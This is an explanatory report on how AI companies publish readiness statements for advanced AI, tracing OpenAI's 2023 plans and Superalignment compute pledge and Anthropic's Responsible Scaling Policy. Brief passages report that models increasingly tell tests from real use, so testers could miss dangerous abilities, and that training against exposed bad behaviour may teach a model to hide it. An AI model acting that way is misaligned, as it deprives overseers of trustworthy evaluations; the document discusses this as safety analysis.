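# How AI companies describe their readiness for highly capable AI, and how observers read what they say

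## What companies mean by readiness, and the ways it is read

A few companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some of their leaders also warn that such AI could do enormous harm, and the companies publish plans, safety policies, test results and essays on how they are preparing for it. A readiness statement is any such document. Most of the best-known ones come from American firms that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The main firms are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; and SpaceX, which makes Grok.

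Observers disagree about how to read what AI companies publish. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he argued that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely and asked the leading companies to slow down. The Indian Express collected the first reactions in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to adopt one of Amodei's proposals, embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that Amodei was right. A day later David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, told Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for Washington. If they did not, he wrote in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big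 AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain.

### Words for the goal

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. These are the usual meanings, but companies freely depart from them. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets that standard depends on which work one counts. Meta's 2026 annual report defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, but does not specify by how much or at which tasks.

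Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that it was likely to arrive if the steady gains from adding computing power continued for only another year or two. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *O abandono da ‘inteligência artificial geral’ e a busca por novos conceitos* (2025) that he has said he always thought of "AGI" as a marketing term. The same article reported that Meta had replaced the term with "personal superintelligence", Microsoft with "humanist superintelligence" and Amazon with "useful general intelligence". According to Exame, the companies wanted to escape the fear and confusion around "AGI" while keeping most of its meaning.

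With definitions this loose, two executives can contradict each other without disagreeing about any fact. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, while Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said in June 2025 that it was possible shortly after 2030. AI may have moved faster than Pichai expected, or the two men may mean different things by AGI. "Singularity" is defined even more loosely. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained in July 2026 that Altman and Musk were both using the word without defining it. He went back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion"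 to follow. Companies now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next.

In autumn 2026 the vocabulary shifted again, partly for political reasons. Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". About a month later, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made the same switch on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", as Tom's Guide noted in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. The new term often refers to ordinary products and services. SpaceX has a "Super Intelligence" segment with $7.6 billion in revenue. The segment rents out computing capacity and runs Grok, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. Asianet Newsable's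 *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that Zuckerberg called Muse, Meta's existing AI assistant, the way to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone" the same week Meta launched about $35 billion of stock offerings.

Companies are more careful in documents that carry legal weight. Caporal's team at the Motley Fool, an investment publisher, searched the 2026 annual reports of 515 large American companies. Of these reports, 437 mentioned AI, but only Meta's mentioned AGI or superintelligence.

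### Kinds of document

An executive's essay is the least constrained form of company statement. The author chooses the subject and the evidence, no outsider has to check it, and it doesn't commit the company to anything, though a specific promise may embarrass the author later. Amodei, for example, opened *Policy on the AI Exponential* with the hobbits of *The Lord of the Rings* trying to hurry a slow-talking tree, to illustrate how slowly legislatures move.

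A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. It is built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Each threshold comes with an if-then commitment, a promise to take a particular step before going on if a model reaches that level. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until the safeguards are ready. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Most of what the frameworks contain is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

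The company that writes a framework usually also applies it and can rewrite it. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise from its 2023 framework; a spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated. Even a legal requirement may not settle which framework counts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law, and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

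With each major new model, a company normally writes and publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards that sometimes draws on the work of outside testers. The card mainly describes the model and contains few promises about the company's future conduct. Mowshowitz says that the major laboratories all test before release and that outside testing has also become standard, but he doubts that the tests do much to constrain the companies. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

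In a risk report, which covers more ground, a company periodically judges the overall risk from its models and explains why it is proceeding. Mowshowitz values the ones he has read from Anthropic and OpenAI because they often contain things that are embarrassing for the authors or alarming for everyone else. That candour depends on goodwill, and he cannot see how a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He supports Amodei's call for independent audits but asks who the auditors would be.

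Securities filings work differently, because American law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common, which makes the page count less significant than it looks. A false statement in a prospectus exposes the company to legal action, but the filing doesn't commit the company to acting safely. Filings also have a slant. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found Anthropic trying to sound like a normal company, playing down both the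 danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

### Five readings

Holden Karnofsky argues for reading these documents as responsible planning. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described if-then commitments as first drafts, vague and thinly justified because a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He argued that companies should therefore release early versions and improve them, as they do with products. He asks critics to look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. On this view, rewriting a promise may be a good sign, whereas Obsolete saw it as backsliding. Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and has since joined Anthropic.

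Other observers see advertising, since talk of vast power, even dangerous power, makes a product sound impressive and helps to sell shares. Marcus thinks outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post from Tech Trenches, traces AI companies' warnings back to 2019 and argues that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. The post admits it has no proof that anyone timed them, and launches are so frequent that some overlap would occur by chance.

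Another complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm to people now. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* comes close to saying this when it turns from the existential risks in the S-1 to Anthropic's admission that nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health and cognitive development. Companies are not the only ones who separate these kinds of risk, and there can be good reasons to do so. Bengio and colleagues, who had covered bias, privacy and copyright in 2025, left them out of their 2026 report to concentrate on risks at the frontier and complement the work of other bodies.

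Sacks was already making the charge of seeking favourable regulation before the September essay. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a regulatory capture strategy built on fear-mongering. The argument is that established companies can afford testing and auditing but newcomers cannot. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes this argument and adds that evaluators whom Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic.

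The last group believes the warnings and finds the response sincere but too weak. Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate, and he finds no explanation for why Amodei expects to notice in time if safe development turns out to be impossible. Liron Shapira, a commentator quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried. He thinks this makes matters worse, because a worried company that builds AI anyway gives everyone else permission to build it too.

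Many of these readings can be true together, because they answer different questions. Whether Amodei believes his warnings is a separate question from whether Anthropic gains from them, and an honest man may well favour a rule that hurts his rivals. The American Conservative grants that he may have benevolent intentions. The Tribune, in *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, welcomed his appeal and suspected it of self-interest in the same article. In a smaller case, Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pivots On AI Under The Cover Of A Superb Quarter* treats this as a safety statement that also suited Meta's business. The distraction charge concerns the effect on public attention, so it could be true whatever the motive.

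Fewer of the readings contradict each other. A plan cannot be both adequate and too weak for the same danger. Reading the statements as advertising rules out sincerity only if it means that executives do not believe what they say. The milder version, that they believe it and it also helps sales, is compatible with the other readings.

### Four questions, and why cost matters

Motives are hard to observe and conduct is easier, so it helps to put the same questions to every readiness statement:

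1. What exactly did the company say?
2. What could outsiders check?
3. What did it cost the company?
4. What happened afterwards?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for example, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman described this as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. They set no numerical limit and named no enforcer. Outsiders will have one thing to follow, since OpenAI promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The fourth question can't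 be answered yet, because the statement was only five days old on 5 December.

The second and third questions rest on the idea of a costly signal, which comes from the study of how rival states convince each other that they mean what they say. In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defined a costly signal as a statement or action that brings the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if the sender fails to follow through. The loss may come immediately, as when a company builds test facilities, or later, as when it submits to continuing verification.

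How much a company gives up by acting matters because an act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would be less likely to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be serious or unserious about the danger. If 90% of both kinds of company would sign a certain pledge, a signature leaves the odds at one to one. If 50% of serious companies would cancel a product that failed a safety test, but only 10% of unserious ones would, a cancellation raises the odds that the company is serious to five to one.

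On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because internal tests showed that it fell short of safety standards, as Arab News reported in *Trump hails ‘morally binding’ AI self-regulation pledge*. The next day, OpenAI's Brockman and the heads of five other companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It calls for internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the commitment has no legal weight, and The Standard found no stated consequence for a company that ignores it (*As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*). A company that wasn't serious about safety could have signed just as easily.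 Cancelling a release gives up sales and gives competitors more time, so it is stronger evidence that a company takes safety seriously.

How much more depends on what the company gained from the cancellation. Sacks argued that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably and that a damaging cyberattack would bring lawsuits, so trading some power for reliability was good business. If he is right, the cancellation cost OpenAI less than it seems. Outsiders could not check this, because only OpenAI knew how well Astra 6.1 would have sold.

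A claim that others can test is more credible, even if making it takes little sacrifice, because a false one is likely to be exposed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without performing the act behind it. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that credibility affects more than reputation, because developers who cannot show one another that they are being careful will cut more corners, for fear that a rival is doing the same.

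A company's statement can be hard to check even when it involves a sacrifice. On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the new one. But even this hostile critic believed Anthropic had delayed something, because the S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

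## OpenAI's plans for AGI and its pledge of computing power, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, OpenAI published three statements on how it would handle AI more capable than people. The first two contained very little that an outsider could later judge as kept or broken, but the third, published in July, included a number and a deadline.

### The February essay

Sam Altman set out OpenAI's general approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023. He wrote that some people in the field thought the dangers of AGI were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning that they threatened humanity's survival. His main practical idea was to release a series of steadily stronger models to the public, so that OpenAI could learn from experience and governments and the public would have time to adjust. He said OpenAI would change course significantly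 if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, but he did not say what evidence would show this.

Altman was a little more definite about outside audits. He thought it important that developers like OpenAI submit to them before releasing new systems, but he promised only to "talk about this in more detail later this year". He said that independent review before training a model might become important "at some point", and so might an agreement to limit how fast the leading developers increased their computing power. He also thought slowing down at critical moments would probably matter, but he described it as something AGI developers would coordinate among themselves, so OpenAI did not commit to slowing down alone.

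The firmest passages described the company's structure. A nonprofit governed OpenAI and could override its commercial interests, a cap limited what shareholders could earn, and a charter clause described helping other developers with safety late in the race instead of competing with them. Outsiders could check these claims, which have held up poorly. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, reported that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft had already given Microsoft a veto over the kind of merger covered by the clause. OpenAI has since become a for-profit company. Longterm Wiki's copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* includes a note from OpenAI, dated 28 October 2025, saying that the description of its structure is out of date.

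On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter disagreed with parts of *Planning for AGI and beyond* but commended Altman for explaining his views clearly and openly. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay objected that releasing ChatGPT had sped up the race between companies and made coordination harder, nearly the opposite of what gradual release was meant to achieve. Bashir (2023) argued in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* that the planning was premature because models like ChatGPT had fundamental limitations, an objection that is much weaker now.

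In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined an oil company that announces excellent plans for dealing with climate change at some unspecified future time while it keeps drilling. He wondered whether such a company was lying, but also whether an honest one would keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never came. The second concern is harder to answer because it does not require bad faith and because Altman had not said when OpenAI would change course.

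### An inspectorate for superintelligence

On 22 May 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains. They wrote that any developer above a threshold of capability or computing power would eventually need to answer to an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed their models. They also suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. They gave no figure for the threshold or the limit.

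They wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold. They wrote that the systems of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. This position is hard to reconcile with Altman's view in February that developers should undergo audits before releasing new systems, and with his Senate testimony that same May. In that testimony he urged federal licensing and external audits, according to a late-2025 comparison of companies' public statements by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

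The exemption weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to keep newcomers out, since small companies and open-source projects would have been exempt until they came near the frontier. It also meant that the proposal asked very little of OpenAI at the time, because the authority did not exist and, by OpenAI's own account, its current products would not have needed approval. OpenAI did say that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require, and it took a step of that kind later in the year with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI was still asking for an international watchdog in 2026.

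OpenAI also said it was building the technology because it expected great benefits and thought that stopping everyone else from building it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. Liron Shapira rejected this conclusion two months later in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. By then OpenAI had announced a research programme of its own.

### A fifth of the computing power

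On 5 July 2023, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give highly rated ones. It depends on people being able to recognise a good answer. Sutskever and Leike argued that the method would fail for superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

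They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at this research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align its more capable successors. To develop a training method, the team would first use AI systems to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge unaided, and study how far a model's good behaviour carried over to tasks that nobody could supervise. Next, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

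OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, by July 2027. According to a footnote, success meant convincing researchers in machine learning and AI safety with evidence and arguments. That test is vague, but it at least leaves the judgment partly to people outside OpenAI.

OpenAI promised to dedicate computing power, or compute, to alignment, in the amount of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The percentage applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to later purchases. As a hypothetical example, if the company had secured 100 units by then, it would have had to dedicate 20 units to alignment, spread over four years however it liked. If it later secured another 900 units, those 20 would be 2% of the total.

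Many readers thought OpenAI had promised more than this. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily include future purchases. Others called it a fifth of the company's computing power. Even on the narrow reading, the amount was substantial. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's remark on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount".

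The announcement was less clear about who would receive the compute. Its opening lines presented the new team and the 20% as parts of one effort. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its chief bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. The purpose was clear, though, and Sutskever and Leike described the effort as an addition to existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on problems such as bias and disinformation.

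Critics at the time mostly attacked the research plan. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary posted to an online forum, argued that a human-level AI researcher would be dangerous, so OpenAI would face some of the problems before it had the tool meant to solve them. It added that punishing a model whenever a test exposed bad behaviour might teach it to hide that behaviour from the test.

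### Ten months

In December 2023 the team published research describing experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The month before, Sutskever, who was the team's most powerful advocate and sat on OpenAI's board, had voted with other members to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike resigned the same week. In a series of posts on 17 May, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Fortune cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. About 25 people moved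 to other parts of the company.

Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on an ordinary budget that managers reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, though one said it had existed from the beginning. One also said that OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

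Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But their story matches what Leike said under his own name. The New Yorker's figure, which Tech Brew reported in 2026, was 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The two investigations may well have relied on some of the same people, so they can't be treated as fully independent. According to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. Some researchers claim that OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

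OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones. In an update on 21 May, OpenAI added that safety work had "always happened across OpenAI".

In a July letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five senators asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not doing so, to state the real percentage. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its 20% promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman restated the promise the next day as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety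 efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

This was a different promise from the one OpenAI had made the previous July, though Altman introduced it as the same one. He left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound bigger. He also replaced superintelligence alignment with safety in general, which made the promise much easier to keep, because work on the safety of existing products now counted.

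### Whether OpenAI broke the pledge

If the promise was to the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke it. The team no longer exists, and everyone who has described its budget puts it far below the promised level. If OpenAI had provided the computing power at an even rate, the team would have received about 4% of the July 2023 total in its ten months. The reported 1% to 2%, if it refers to the same total, is less than half of that.

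If the promise was to the problem of superintelligence alignment, whoever worked on it, it is less certain whether OpenAI kept it. The company has until July 2027 and never committed to a schedule. It may already have met the literal target, because a share of its 2023 computing power is small compared with what it has acquired since. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote in April 2026 that the alignment team was among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes, and that it did the same kind of work as the original group. Mowshowitz, who quotes this, accepts that the work is worthwhile but doubts that it could ever align a superintelligence, and he believes that OpenAI did not honour its commitment. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it has used for alignment since.

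The research goal has the same deadline, July 2027. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 people inside the leading companies were still saying nobody had solved alignment.

OpenAI did not have to spend anything when it made the pledge. Leike told the New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool", meaning that it persuaded worried researchers to stay. Falling short broke no contract with a customer, investor or regulator, but it did some damage to the company's reputation and probably led some staff to leave. By August 2024, nearly half of those who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

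Lawfare thought the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible advantages in putting safety researchers among the people who build the models, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Later reorganisations make his hopeful view harder to defend. OpenAI later dissolved its AGI Readiness team and, in 2026, the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

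### The November 2025 statement

OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* on 6 November 2025 without naming an author. It discusses many of the same topics as the 2023 texts.

| Subject | The three texts of 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome named | Human extinction | "Potentially catastrophic" risks |
| Outside audits | Developers like OpenAI should undergo them before releasing new systems | No mention of audits; leading companies should agree on shared safety principles |
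| Slowing down | Coordination to slow down will probably be important; a possible yearly limit on AI progress | Safety research can inform a decision on whether the whole field should slow down |
| International oversight | An authority with powers to inspect and restrict | Close work with the executive branch and with agencies of several countries |
| Compute for alignment | 20% of the amount secured by July 2023 | No figure |
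| Rules for existing AI | No licences or audits below a threshold | Minimal new regulation, and no patchwork of state laws |

OpenAI kept one idea almost unchanged in its 2025 text, that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it. This is the strongest statement in the text, and it applies to OpenAI too, but the company did not say how anyone would establish that a system was under control. In most of the rest, OpenAI recommended that the industry, governments and society at large share research, measure the effects of AI and build defences like those of the cybersecurity industry. It set itself no new deadline and did not promise a specific amount of anything.

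OpenAI also kept the exemption for ordinary AI, which came to cover more capable systems. In both May 2023 and November 2025, the models OpenAI was selling qualified for lighter regulation. By November 2025 the exemption covered almost all uses of "today's technology", which OpenAI said could outperform the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions.

Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) called the text one of the company's "starkest warnings yet". That description is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had written about human extinction in July 2023. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* focused more on the timing, since OpenAI was preparing major commercial moves and Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team within days.

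Altman's language had changed more than the company's. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In January 2023 he said that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", as quoted in Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (2023). That spring he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2025 he wrote about giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" to spread the benefits of AGI widely, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). Three months later he told senators that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he predicted that living through the transition would feel "impressive but manageable". The Future of Life Institute, which collected several of these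 statements, concluded that he had tempered his warnings.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, whom the company had thanked in the acknowledgments of its May 2023 proposal, saw the same drift in its official writing. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting history in a new account of its approach to safety, in which the company attributed its caution over GPT-2, a 2019 model, to outdated assumptions. In posts on X quoted by Fortune (2025), he said OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Alexander had feared nearly the same outcome two years earlier.

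Mowshowitz thinks Altman stressed the risks when that helped OpenAI and played them down when it did not, though he allows that Altman may have stayed candid for longer than was good for business. In the interview quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman explained that some people want a leader whose views never change, but he works in a field that changes extremely quickly. OpenAI's position changed again in 2026, when the company called for mandatory federal safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

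## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and eleven others have since done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had pledged computing power for research. Anthropic instead promised to stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, and it set out in advance how it would decide whether they had. It withdrew the promise in February 2026.

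### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 2, which might produce information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be much use. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. A catastrophe meant something like a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined.

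Anthropic had to have some safeguards in place before it trained a model of a given level. These mostly protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. At ASL-3, the weights had to be secure enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a government could do so only at significant expense. Other safeguards had to be ready before anyone used the model, even inside the company. For ASL-3, world-class experts would spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously harmful help from the model, and they had to fail.

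Anthropic promised to test a model for signs of the next level every three months and each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved, so it rises with better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering the warning at one test and grow fourfold before the next. The next test would give the warning with a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) remaining.

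If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the warning was false. If it was, Anthropic could write a better test and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and installed the protections for the weights. If a model had already reached the next level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

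Anthropic therefore committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's proposals for AI companies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

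The promise demanded little of Anthropic in 2023, because Claude 2 was well short of ASL-3. Later, keeping it would mean losing sales during a pause, and breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Outsiders had limited means of checking compliance, since Anthropic ran most of the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes, and in an October 2024 entry it admitted several lapses in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests had not been explicitly designed to provide the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic thought the risk from this was minimal but acknowledged that it had no method for predicting such a margin with confidence.

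### The escape clause

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could substantially loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. Its example was a case where a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it. But in a footnote about how to assign safety levels, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

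In October 2024, version 2.0 widened the exception to cover something close to that excuse. Williams and Freund quote both versions. Under the new clause, also in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. The other developer could now be an ordinary competitor rather than a rogue state on the verge of causing a disaster.

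Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with a summary that calls the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 (2025) opens the same way. Anyone who read only the summary would have taken the promise as unconditional, because the policy explained in a footnote that it depended on competitors. Much of the later quarrel over whether Anthropic broke its word goes back to this mismatch between the summary and the footnote.

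Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect. It required Anthropic to make a case that a model was comfortably below each capability threshold. If Anthropic couldn't, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

That rule took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

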